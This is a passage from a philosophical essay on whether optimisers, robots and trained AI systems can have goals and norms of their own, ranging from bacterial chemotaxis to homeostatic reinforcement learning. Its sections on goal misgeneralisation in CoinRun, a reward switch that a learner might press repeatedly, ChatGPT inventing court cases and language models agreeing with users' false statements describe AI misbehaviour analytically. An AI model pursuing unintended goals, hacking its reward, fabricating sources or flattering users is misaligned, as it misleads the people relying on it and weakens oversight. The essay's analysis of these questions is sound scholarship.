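The catalyst speeds up this same reaction, and it decays, so a cell without supplies loses it. The only link to movement is that the chance of tumbling at each moment is proportional to the concentration of catalyst. A cell whose metabolism is doing well therefore tumbles constantly and stays where it is, and a cell whose metabolism is doing badly swims off in a random walk. (Real *E. coli* mostly does something cleverer, since it lengthens its runs while conditions improve.)

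Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square, and the cells gathered round a source of food. When a second food was plentiful everywhere, they did not gather round the first, because they were already doing well enough to stay put. In another run, the cells gathered at two different foods in two corners. When the experimenters added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, the cells left that corner and kept to the other. They also moved away from a poison, which they could detect only because it slowed their metabolism.

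In the fifth experiment, the food on the right-hand side was useless without a compound found only in a strip on the left. Cells that had not visited the strip swam straight past the food, while those that had picked up the compound stayed and fed. The last experiment combined gradients of the material and the energy source with a patch of toxin. The cells settled where the combination let the metabolism run well enough, rather than where either supply was highest. Egbert and colleagues suggest an even harder case, in which two compounds are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell that steers by metabolism would approach the mixture and move away from either compound alone, even if none of its ancestors had met them, whereas a cell that relies on receptors would have to evolve special machinery to do the same.

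A simulated version of Adler's mutant would ignore galactose. Some real bacteria behave like this. *Azospirillum brasilense*, which lives in soil, doesn't swim towards chemicals that closely resemble its foods but that it can't use. If experimenters block its use of one food, it stops seeking that food but still seeks others. Since 1969, evidence of similar behaviour has emerged even in *E. coli*. Igor Zhulin and colleagues observed cells swimming towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those that Adler had tested. *E. coli* also moves towards oxygen only if it can use it. Fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts directly on the switch in its motors and makes tumbling more likely, which is the kind of link between metabolism and movement that the model assumes.

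The model has limits as an answer to Adler. Egbert and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and leave open how likely its particular mechanism is in nature. Swimming takes no energy in the model, and the food never runs out. They also report that the catalyst doesn't need to speed up its own production, since a simpler reaction would have given much of the same behaviour. But that circular reaction was what made the cells a model of self-maintenance. The steering depends on a substance that happens to track how well the cell is doing, and a cell could have such a substance without making itself.

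The programmers decided that more catalyst would make the cells tumble more. If they had connected the two the other way round, the cells would have swum away from food and tumbled in place where they were starving. A cell's metabolism does not determine which way this connection runs. In nature, selection presumably did, by removing the lineages that had it wrong. So even a bacterium that steers by its own metabolism steers towards health because of its ancestry.

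Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two designs in another simulation and found that each, in its basic form, fails to keep a cell alive in some situations. A simple switch between them combined them effectively, and there is evidence that *E. coli* has both. The cell therefore seems to steer partly by its present needs and partly by signs that were reliable for its ancestors, and neither Adler's experiments nor the model supports the view that it uses only one of these.

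### Dying for others

In most of these cases, what helps the cell survive also helps it leave descendants, but self-sacrifice is an exception. Some strains of *E. coli* carry a gene for a toxin called colicin, which cells can release only by bursting. When conditions are bad, a small share of the cells make the toxin and die releasing it. The toxin kills competing bacteria nearby, but their sister cells carry a protein that makes them immune, so they get the space and food.

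If the standard is a cell's own survival, bursting is the worst thing the cell could do. Yet the cell has a gene whose function is to make it burst, so bursting is not an accident or a breakdown. Nor can it be described as a mistaken attempt to survive.

Natural selection explains the bursting without difficulty. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour an act that harms the individual performing it if

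r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the individual gives up, b is the number of extra offspring that others have as a result, and r measures how closely they are related to it. Suppose the bursting cell would have left 1 surviving descendant, and its toxin allows its neighbours to leave 5 more. If the neighbours are all its clones, r is 1, and the benefit of 5 easily exceeds the loss of 1. If r were only 0.1, the benefit would count as 0.5, and selection would act against bursting. The salmon fits the same rule more simply. A Pacific salmon that saved its strength for the journey back to sea would leave fewer young than one that spent everything on spawning, so the genes for spending everything spread.

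But this reply gives up the idea that the standard belongs to the individual. Hamilton's rule does not make death good for the cell that bursts. The benefit goes to a gene or a family of cells, and it arrives after the cell is gone. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno have offered a similar reply from the organisational side, that a self-maintaining system can extend over several generations. On that view, the salmon's spawning does help to maintain the system, because parents and young belong to one continuing organisation. This rescues the theory by treating the single salmon as part of a larger system, but it also makes it harder to claim that a cell is the simplest thing with a good of its own.

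People are an even harder case. Hamilton's rule may help to explain why a parent would die for two or three children, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save unrelated comrades has an r close to zero to them, and a hunger striker may leave no children and save nobody's life. Humans also do things every day that serve neither survival nor reproduction. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, cites nail-biting and smoking as counterexamples to the psychologist Edward Reed's attempt to explain intentions by analogy with natural selection. Nail-biting does nothing for survival, and smoking harms it.

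Defenders of biological autonomy reply that organisms acquire new norms as they live. A habit partly shares a cell's circular structure, since smoking produces a craving that leads to more smoking. Whatever sustains the habit can then count as good by the habit's own norm, even if it damages the lungs. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher hold that complex organisms have several layers of norms, including social and linguistic ones, which can become partly independent of metabolic needs and even conflict with them. A soldier who has learned what he owes his comrades would fail by that standard if he stayed in cover.

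This reply is a more plausible account of human life than one based on survival or genes. But if any self-sustaining pattern of activity can give rise to norms, being alive is only one source of norms among several, and the argument that only living things have them needs another premise. The reply also doesn't fully explain the hunger striker. Her habits and convictions end when she dies, so her death cannot serve to continue them. The cause she shares with others may continue, but then the standard for judging her act belongs at least partly to a community, much as the bursting cell's standard belongs to its lineage.

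Social norms have one advantage over the bacterium's, because a recruit's comrades can tell him that he has misunderstood his duty, while no one corrects a bacterium. De Pinedo García discusses an argument, inspired by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that following a rule requires a difference between being right and seeming right to oneself, and that a creature may be able to learn this difference only if others correct it. But the argument would also deny norms to solitary animals, and most people who have watched a spider repair a badly placed thread will find that hard to accept.

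The feeling view has the least trouble with self-sacrifice, because it doesn't imply that agents always act for their own good. The hunger striker's suffering is bad for her, but she accepts it for the sake of something else, which is what Sen meant by commitment. This suggests that the other two accounts conflate how well a system is faring with whether its action succeeds, which differ when a cell bursts and dies but its action succeeds completely.

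### Putting in the zero

Unlike a utility function, each of the three grounds also provides a zero point that separates bad outcomes from those that are merely less good.

If survival determines what is good or bad for a system, the neutral point is where its margin of safety neither grows nor shrinks. For the cell that uses 2 units of energy a day, a patch supplying exactly 2 is neutral, a patch supplying 3 is good, and one supplying 1 is bad. Changing the scores can't make the last patch good, because the cell there will still run down. Survival determines whether an outcome is good or bad, but not by how much. How much worse it is to lose a unit with 1 left than with 6 is unclear, and Di Paolo's definition requires a response only when the system is near the limit of what it can survive.

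A zero in a cell's signals may not mark the point between good and bad for the cell. The steady state of the receptors in *E. coli* looks like such a point, because the cell runs longer when an attractant gets stronger and returns to normal when the attractant's concentration stops changing. But the mutant that cannot use galactose has the same steady state, even though it gains nothing from more galactose.

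If success under natural selection is measured against rivals, the zero point between good and bad shifts whenever the rivals improve, even if the cell and its surroundings stay the same. One surviving descendant per cell is an obvious candidate for a fixed zero, because at that rate a lineage just replaces itself. But selection depends on relative reproduction. If rival lineages average 1.2 descendants per cell, a lineage that averages 1.1 is growing in number while shrinking as a share of the population. Millikan can avoid this problem by asking only whether a part has performed its function, but that standard has just two values, like the one Di Paolo found too coarse.

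Feeling has the most familiar zero point, an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. This point may be hard to locate when someone with a sore leg is enjoying a good book, but it is clear what being above or below it would mean.

On the usual assumptions, AlphaZero is close to a system that optimises but cannot die, evolve or feel. Its developers scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but nothing about AlphaZero makes a draw the right zero point. A loss is worse than a draw by these scores, but none of the three grounds makes a loss bad for AlphaZero.

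The three grounds have different implications for whether AlphaZero acts. Barandiaran and Di Paolo's definition requires an agent to have a norm of its own, so for them AlphaZero is not an agent. Someone who bases norms on selection will say that a system with no history of selection has no functions of its own to perform or fail to perform, and will ask whether anything else in its past could give it some. Someone who thinks that only feeling makes things good or bad is not yet committed to any view about action, and can consistently hold that AlphaZero plays chess on purpose but has nothing to gain by winning.

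## Whether a machine's goals can be its own

AlphaZero plays to win because its developers rewarded winning. For many critics of machine agency that settles the matter, since a system that pursues only what somebody else set for it is that person's instrument. Jaeger makes this case at length. His argument has three premises:

1. An agent acts on goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if it arises from that system's organisation.
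3. An artificial optimiser's goals come from its makers.

If all three are true, an artificial optimiser is not an agent, however well it performs.

Parts of Jaeger's argument come from earlier work. For the second premise he cites the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson, who wrote in 2013 and 2014 that an organism's goals, unlike a machine's, originate inside it. He also cites a 2005 paper by Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria for the more practical point that a machine able to build its own body would need much more flexible materials than engineers have. For the third premise he says that people supply a language model's instructions, objective and training data, and the computer it runs on. In his view, somebody has given the model the job of completing text, however freely it seems to work.

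### Working for somebody else

A gardener who dislikes roses plants a rose bed because her employer wants one. Planting it is her action, even though the goal is her employer's. Lawyers and estate agents spend most of their working day pursuing other people's goals, and they are plainly acting when they do. The first premise is therefore false if it means that every action must serve a goal of the agent's own.

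Jaeger could reply that the gardener has taken on the employer's goal in return for wages, and that she wants the wages for reasons nobody assigned to her. She can also resign. On this reading, an agent needs *some* goals of its own, but a particular action need not serve them. This is more plausible, but it requires Jaeger to show that an algorithm has no goals of its own at all. He says that an algorithm always acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all, but an estate agent also acts on behalf of others and still has goals of her own.

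Even the weaker premise has awkward cases. Suppose a cult leader has replaced all of a follower's ambitions with his own, and she has no independent reason left to obey him. She still cooks, recruits and hands out leaflets, and most people would say that she does these things, though perhaps not freely. A defender can point out that she also eats, sleeps and pulls her hand away from a hot stove, so she has kept some goals that the leader did not give her. But she has these goals because she is a living body, so this defence of the first premise depends on the second.

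### A robot with a sleeping owner

Dennett attacked the second premise in the 1980s. He began with the coin detector in an American vending machine. Its makers built it to detect quarters, so it makes a mistake if it accepts a metal slug. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama minted a coin, the quarter-balboa, that vending machines could not distinguish from a quarter. If somebody ships the device to Panama to accept these coins, accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake. Nothing inside the device has changed, but its purpose has, because that depends on the people who use it.

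Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine but deny that anything similar is true of people. Dennett thought it was, and he used a story to explain why. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. A fixed building might be demolished to make way for a motorway, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to find energy, notice danger, and compete or form alliances with other people's robots. It will form goals that you never thought of, and some of its projects may last a century. Some may be mistakes, and another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you.

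If a goal's origin determines whose it is, none of the robot's goals are its own, because you built it to keep you alive. But Richard Dawkins described organisms in much the same way in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), as survival machines that preserve their genes. People can use contraception even though it stops them from passing on their genes, just as the robot can desert its owner. Dennett concluded that our purposes are as derived as the robot's, and that this doesn't make them less real. A critic who says that derived goals are never a system's own therefore has to say the same about people's goals.

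A critic can reply that a goal is borrowed only if someone else had it first. The robot's goal comes from your wish to survive, whereas genes want nothing and natural selection has no foresight. Dennett replied that selection still favours features for reasons. That shows that our goals have an explanation outside us, but not that someone else had them first, so the critic seems to be right on this point. However, if our goals are our own because nobody set them, any goal that a machine acquires without anyone setting it should also be the machine's own.

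Theorists of self-maintenance reply instead that, whatever selection did in the past, the basis of a cell's goals exists now only because the cell keeps remaking it. By contrast, as Jaeger points out, people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. On this view, whether a goal belongs to a system depends more on what sustains the goal today than on its distant origin.

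This is a difference between organisms and nearly all machines, but remaking preserves whatever is already there. A woman's brain renews the molecules that store an advertising jingle just as it renews those that store her love for her children. If Dennett's robot made new memory chips and copied its instructions onto them as the old ones failed, it would be remaking the basis of its goal, but the goal would still be the one you gave it. A defender can say that a robot that rebuilt *all* its parts would have a second goal, to keep itself going, and that this goal would be its own. Jaeger treats staying alive as an organism's primary goal, one that nobody told it to pursue. But then self-maintenance makes only that goal the organism's own, and its other goals are its own only if they serve that one.

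### The goal that training produced

The third premise needs to be restated before anyone can test it. It has to mean that an optimiser's goals come from its makers instead of from its own organisation, because something can have a maker and still be an agent. If chemists assembled a living bacterium from bottled ingredients to break down spilled oil, it would feed, repair itself and be able to die like any other bacterium. Jaeger would presumably count it as an agent, and he predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

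An experiment from the early 2020s shows that a maker's intentions may have little to do with the result. It used CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained systems cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts on the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin on the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

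In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained a system to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they tested it with the coin in random places that it could reach, it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. Similarly, a simulated mouse trained in a maze with cheese always in the top right-hand corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers wanted.

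A common training rule shows how this can happen. After an attempt that earned a total reward G, the rule changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, so that the actions it took become more likely:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ gives the direction to change θ to raise that probability, and α is a small step size. The designer's goal affects the update only through G. Suppose one designer gives 10 points for the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the spot beside the wall. In training the coin is always on that spot, so any given attempt gets the same G under either scheme. If both designers start from the same network and use the same random numbers, they will end up with the same system, even though they wanted different things.

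Later work supports this explanation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the system typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. But when the coins in training could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, the system learned to collect them wherever they were. Di Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the error became less common as they varied the coin's position more often. So the error came from training levels that gave the system no reason to prefer the coin to the wall, and was not an unavoidable result of training by reward.

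A system with the wrong goal can also look like one that has partly learned the right one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard system trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, up and right, and down and right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained system didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it, so it may have scored 3.63 percentage points higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

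These experiments refute the third premise if it means that makers *choose* an optimiser's goals, because nobody chose running to the wall. They don't refute it if it means only that makers *cause* the goals, because the designers picked the levels, and Jaeger says that people often impose objectives on a system indirectly, through its data. But parents also cause many of their children's goals without choosing them, and those goals still belong to the children.

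### What reward does

Textbooks usually describe a reinforcement learning system as maximising its reward, which suggests that reward is its goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward shapes a system during training but need not be what the trained system pursues. To make the difference testable, he defined a *reward optimiser* as a system that gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. For example, a reward optimiser trained with reward to get pizza would give up the pizza to keep the reward. The system in CoinRun doesn't look like a reward optimiser, because it runs past 10 points it could easily collect.

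Suppose the robot in the tank learns by the rule above, and the tank contains a switch that adds 10 to its reward without giving it any sugar. If the robot never presses the switch during training, the rule has no rewarded press to reinforce. If it presses the switch once by accident, the rule makes pressing more likely, and the robot may end up doing little else. But a program that plans by predicting the reward from each option would press the switch as soon as it had learned what the switch did.

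Turner's claim therefore depends on how a system learns and chooses. In 2023 he added a note saying that the essay concerns systems trained by rules like the one above, without a model of their environment. Others think the essay still gives too much weight to an exception. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments to settle the question. Turner's argument shows that nobody can infer a system's goal from its reward function, but it doesn't establish that trained systems never pursue reward.

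### Unintended goals

The fact that nobody intended the CoinRun system to run to the wall is not enough to make running there its own goal. Nobody intends a supermarket trolley with a bent wheel to veer left, but veering left is not the trolley's goal. The CoinRun system is a better candidate, since it jumps over obstacles to keep going right. Even so, it is hard to say what would count as success for it.

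*Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes two senses of "goal", the measure of success on which feedback is based and the state the system has learned to bring about. People keep learning throughout life, so feedback keeps changing what they aim for as they act. A system that stops learning after training can still adjust its actions, but not its target. The CoinRun system's measure of success was getting the coin, but it learned to reach the end of the level. When it runs past a coin to the wall, it fails by the first standard and succeeds by the second. On Butlin's account, the function of learning sets the standard, which would presumably be getting the coin.

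Nothing in the system's behaviour shows which standard is right. It doesn't turn back when it misses a coin, and it would behave the same way if its designers announced that they had always wanted it to reach the wall. The same ambiguity appears in another maze experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, in which a system that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem. This is an error only if the designers meant it to look for lines rather than yellow things. As with the coin detector in Panama, whether the system is mistaken depends on what somebody else wants from it.

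A goal that starts outside a person can become her own. A girl may take up the piano to please a teacher and still play thirty years later, after the teacher has died. She now gives up other things to play, is unhappy when she can't, and would not stop if someone reminded her why she started. An animal can meet some of these conditions without being able to reflect on its goals. The CoinRun system meets none of them. It refutes the third premise of Jaeger's argument as stated, but it is a poor counterexample to his conclusion.

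### Deciding what matters

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues have since also argued, in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), that before an organism can optimise anything, it has to pick out the few features of its surroundings that matter from indefinitely many. A walker who hears a branch crack behind her attends to the sound without first considering and dismissing the number of leaves on the nearest tree. Following Savage, they call such surroundings a *large world*. In a *small world*, such as chess, somebody has already specified every possible state and action. Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms exist only in small worlds.

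The argument combines two claims. The first is that features of the world can be relevant to a system only if something is good or bad for it. The second is that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms work out what is relevant. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if a computer could predict everything a bacterium did, starving would still be bad for the bacterium. And there might be a physical process that no computer could reproduce, even though nothing about it was good or bad for anyone.

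The claim about caring is partly right, because relevance does depend on a goal. To a nurse deciding which patients to treat first, a falling blood pressure is relevant and the colour of a patient's shoes is not. But the patient's life is at stake, not the nurse's. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that the nurse cares about her patients, or at least about her job, while a chess program cares about nothing. Yet a threat to its queen affects what the program does, and the colour of the board does not. They would have to say that the threat is relevant to winning but not to the program, because winning is not the program's own goal. The argument about borrowed goals was meant to establish that conclusion, so the claim about caring, which assumes it, cannot give it independent support.

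"Is a Rational Optimiser an Agent?" also claims that a system has no reason to act unless it can perish, or at least suffer strain or damage. But an indestructible person who enjoyed music would have a reason to put on a record. If feeling can supply a motive without any danger, fragility may explain why living things have motives without being the only possible source of motives.

Their main argument about computation is that treating the task of finding what is relevant as an optimisation problem leads to a regress. To solve the problem, a program needs a *search space*, the set of possibilities it will compare. But to define the search space, somebody has to know which features might matter. Finding those features is another optimisation problem, which needs its own search space, and so on. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because the system must first recognise which rule suits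 its situation.

The regress stops if a system responds to certain features without having searched for them. No *E. coli* cell ever searched through all the chemicals in the gut to pick out the few that its receptors detect. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's responses as habits that evolved by trial and error over countless generations. Training could produce such habits in a machine. Programmers do still provide the frame within which the machine works, as Jaeger and colleagues object, but a bacterium is also confined to the frame it inherits, and they say that it can develop new models of its world only through evolution. If a fixed frame ruled out agency, bacteria would not be agents either. The cell differs from a robot because it makes its own receptors, whereas somebody else fits the robot's sensors, and that is a difference in self-production rather than computation.

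Jaeger and colleagues compare their claim to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. They are probably right that nobody could write a complete theory of relevance, but that doesn't rule out a program that can pick out what is relevant. Nobody can fully define what makes a face look friendly, yet people recognise friendly faces and neural networks can learn to sort them.

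Jaeger and colleagues also rely on a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that an algorithmic model of a system whose parts produce one another must always leave something out. Jaeger accepts that programs can generate self-producing patterns, as John von Neumann showed with an imaginary grid of simple cells, but he thinks such simulations remain incomplete. If Rosen was right, some of what organisms do cannot be computed, but that would not show that the missing part is what makes them agents. And because Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm can imitate the process to some extent, a machine's successes, however many, could not be evidence against their view.

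### Can an optimiser respond to a norm?

Radha Sarma reaches a similar verdict on machines in *Agency and Architectural Limits* (February 2026), which calls optimisers sophisticated instruments. Sarma's objection concerns how an optimiser treats its goals, wherever they came from. An agent must be able to treat some limits as ones that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing, which Sarma calls *incommensurability*. It must also be able to stop when such a limit is under threat, without first calculating that stopping would score best. Sarma calls this *apophatic responsiveness*. For example, a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm can stop relying on them, while an autopilot keeps computing a course from the bad readings.

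Sarma argues that training by human feedback rules out both capacities. Designers have to combine accuracy, politeness, safety and their other aims into one number. If accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user can earn 101, the system will give up accuracy. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, after it told them the cases were real. On Sarma's analysis, ChatGPT had not malfunctioned, because it produced the sort of confident, well-formatted answer that its training favoured.

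An optimiser can have limits that are closed to trade, however. If F is the set of forbidden actions, a program can choose

a* = argmax E[U | a], over all actions a that are not in F

This program never chooses a forbidden action, however high its score, because it never compares forbidden actions with the others. (Treated as a preference, the ban violates the continuity axiom, so no single utility function represents it.) Sarma replies that such a ban is management from outside, and that a finite list of forbidden actions cannot replace a norm, because a norm applies to situations that nobody foresaw. The point about lists is good, but it is an objection to one way of writing norms down, and it would apply equally to a person who knew only the list.

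Uncertainty makes strict limits difficult for people as well as machines. Suppose the robot in the tank must never enter the toxin. Its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, so if its readings are independent, each "food" reading multiplies the odds of food by four. After four such readings the odds are 256 to 1, which leaves a 0.4 per cent chance of toxin. A robot that tolerated no risk would never move. With a threshold of 1 per cent it could approach after the fourth reading, but whoever chooses that threshold has to weigh the value of food against the danger of poison. Similarly, a driver who would never kill someone for convenience still accepts a small risk of doing so by driving to the shops. If accepting any such threshold counts as trading away a limit, then people don't have the kind of limits Sarma requires.

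The obvious objection to Sarma's argument is that people also optimise for things such as money or status. Sarma replies by separating two kinds of optimisation. In the *behavioural* kind, a person pursues a measure but can stop, as when an executive who is maximising earnings refuses to break the law. In the *constitutive* kind, maximising an objective determines every change in the system's state. Natural selection optimised our ancestors, but it produced people with dispositions that used to help, such as a liking for sugar, rather than people who calculate how to have the most descendants. Sarma concludes that people are not constitutive optimisers.

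But this answer seems to apply to trained networks as well. Training optimised the CoinRun system to collect coins, but the system learned to run right, and it does so even when this earns no reward. When a language model answers a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one according to those probabilities. The reward model that shaped it in training is normally not running. Sarma says that the outputs still follow paths that training optimised, but a person's liking for sugar likewise follows a path that natural selection optimised. Sarma aims the argument at language models, but it fits the robot in the tank better, because the robot computes the best action from fixed scores every time it chooses.

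Behaviour cannot settle the matter either. Sarma accepts that no outside observer could establish that a system has the required alarm, and says that failures can only show its absence. Language models often agree with a user's false statements, and Sarma takes this as a sign that they have no limits to enforce. People flatter one another too, but Sarma says that they have the capacity to stop and are failing to use it. Since the behaviour is the same, this distinction has to rest on a claim about how each works inside, and for trained networks that claim is doubtful.

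Sarma's test would also exclude the organisms that Jaeger uses as his model of agency. *Salmonella* weighs the attraction of serine against the repulsion of indole, and as far as anyone knows, it has no limit that it would keep to regardless of how much food was available. By Sarma's standard, Jaeger's simplest agent is an instrument too, so critics of machine agency can't simply combine the two arguments.

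## Machines with needs and agents built on language models

Critics of machine agency often say that a machine has nothing at stake. One response is to build a machine that has something of its own to keep in order. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby did this in the 1940s with the homeostat, a set of four connected boxes, each with a magnet that swung on a pivot. Each magnet's position controlled the current its box sent to the others, and those currents moved the magnets. When a magnet swung too far from the middle of its range, a switch in its box stepped to another of 25 settings, which changed how the box reacted to incoming currents. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and they kept stepping until one held all the magnets near the middle.

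According to *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023), Ashby saw *homeostasis*, the regulation of internal conditions within limits, as a basic principle of intelligence, and he designed the homeostat to demonstrate it. Unlike a thermostat wired to an air conditioner, the homeostat can recover when its corrections have the wrong effect. If Ashby reversed a connection so that a correction pushed a magnet further out, the switches started stepping again until they reached settings that worked with the reversed connection. Kenton and colleagues require this kind of adaptation of an agent, so the homeostat is a better candidate for agency than the thermostat. But it has no more at stake than the thermostat does, because Ashby chose where the magnets should be, and a magnet stuck at the end of its range did the homeostat no harm.

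### Robots that can come to harm

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has long argued that feelings express how well a body is doing. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) apply this idea to robots. They complain that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals never say whose goals they mean, and they propose that a robot's highest goal should be self-preservation. They look to soft robotics for suitable bodies, since engineers in that field had already made electronic skins that locate damage and circuits that heal themselves. They suggest that, under certain conditions, a machine that regulated such a body might acquire a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour, as animals do through feeling.

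A later team that includes Damasio tried to specify exactly what such a robot would need. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an embodied agent as part of its own environment, so events there can change its sensors, its policy or its means of acting, as well as what it observes. The agent is also *mortal*, meaning it can enter states from which it cannot recover. Most simulated learners meet these conditions only in part. Training changes their policies, but nothing in the simulated world can blind them or break a limb, and they start again after dying. When the character in CoinRun dies, for example, the program begins another level with the character intact.

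Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent under these conditions has to keep its options open if it is to last. They measure those options by *empowerment*, the agent's capacity to influence which future state comes about. In the simplest case, where each action leads with certainty to a different result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible results. A robot that can move in four directions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a damaged wheel limits it to moving forwards and backwards, it has 1 bit, and if it breaks down completely, it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. They add that other agents can widen or narrow what a robot can do, so a robot that plans far enough ahead may come to protect the people around it.

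The argument's weak point is the step from being mortal to having a drive to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that persisting is an embodied agent's fundamental drive, but a candle flame can go out for good and does nothing to prevent it. A breakable robot that earns points for sugar will protect itself only as far as that helps it reach more sugar. It would make a fatal dive into the tank if that earned more points than years of careful foraging. Mortality gives a system something to lose, but a tendency to avoid the loss has to come from elsewhere, such as natural selection or a designer.

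### A reward that depends on hunger

A designer who wants to supply that tendency needs a reward that reflects the state of the machine. For the robot in the tank, food was worth 10 points whether the robot had just fed or was about to run down. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, replace this fixed value with one that depends on need. Their model is about animals, but it works equally well as a recipe for machines. It describes the body by a list of quantities, such as temperature and glucose, each with an ideal level or *setpoint*. The *drive* is the distance between the present state and the setpoints:

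D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its setpoint, and n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The simplest version to calculate has a single quantity, energy, and sets n = 2 and m = 1, so the drive is the square of the deficit. (Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to match what animals do.) Suppose a robot is 4 units short of energy and takes in a meal of 3. Its drive falls from 16 to 1, which gives a reward of 15. If the robot is only 1 unit short, the same meal takes it 2 units past the setpoint, so its drive rises from 1 to 4 and the reward is −3. The designer has not assigned a value to food, but by the robot's own reward, food is good for it when it is hungry and bad for it when it is full.

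Without discounting, the total of such rewards depends only on the first and last states, because every rise in drive cancels against a later fall. For example, a robot with a deficit of 4 can eat 4 units at once and earn 16. It can also let its deficit grow to 10, which earns 16 − 100 = −84, and then eat 10 units, which earns 100. The total is again 16, although the robot may have come close to failure on the way. Discounting makes eating at once the better choice, since with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it still earns 16, while letting the deficit grow first earns −84 + 0.9 × 100 = 6.

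Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result, which takes one line if time moves in steps. Writing Dₜ for the drive at step t, the total discounted reward is

Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the starting drive D₀ is fixed, the policy that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of later drives whenever γ is below 1. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals should prefer earlier rewards. This equivalence also shows that seeking reward and regulating a body can be the same activity, so an optimiser and a self-regulating system can behave in the same way.

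The same reward can lead a learner to act before a deficit appears, which a thermostat can't do. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received an injection of alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day their body temperature fell sharply, but over eight days the fall disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that their bodies had been warming up in advance. A simulated learner could choose whether to warm itself after the cue, and it learned to do so because a smaller disturbance meant a smaller punishment.

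### Is a simulated need a need?

The designer of the hungry robot still chose its setpoint. If the battery holds 10 units and she moves the setpoint from 10 to 0, the same equations will reward the robot for draining its battery, and it will learn to do that just as well. In this respect the setpoint is another number supplied from outside, like the 10 points for sugar. But the robot stops working when its battery is empty, whatever the setpoint. A physical robot can therefore work only within a certain range of conditions, and its setpoint may lie inside or outside that range. In animals, natural selection has mostly kept setpoints within the range in which the animal can survive.

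A purely simulated robot may have no such range. Suppose its "energy" is a number in a program that affects only its reward. The computer runs equally well at 10 and at 0. A programmer could create a real need by making the program erase itself when the number reaches zero. The program's existence would then depend on the number, so the objection that a simulated storm gets nobody wet would not apply. This need would resemble a prisoner's need to obey an armed guard more than her need for food, because someone else created it and could remove it. The programmer could delete one line, and the program would run as well as before.

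*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) describes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as restoring homeostasis when it returns to its charging station. The Roomba does depend on its charge, and no programmer can remove that dependence by changing its code. But running out of charge does it little lasting harm. It works as before once someone recharges it, whereas a mouse that has starved to death cannot be revived with food. Charging the battery also doesn't help the Roomba replace its worn brushes.

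Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. They distinguish reward from *concern*, a respect in which things can go better or worse for a system because of how it is organised. Calling a variable "energy" or "pain" does not make it a concern. For that, they require that the variable

- helps to maintain the organisation that lets the system operate,
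- constrains what the system does in several areas of its activity,
- leaves the system vulnerable if someone disturbs it, and
- can change through the system's own history.

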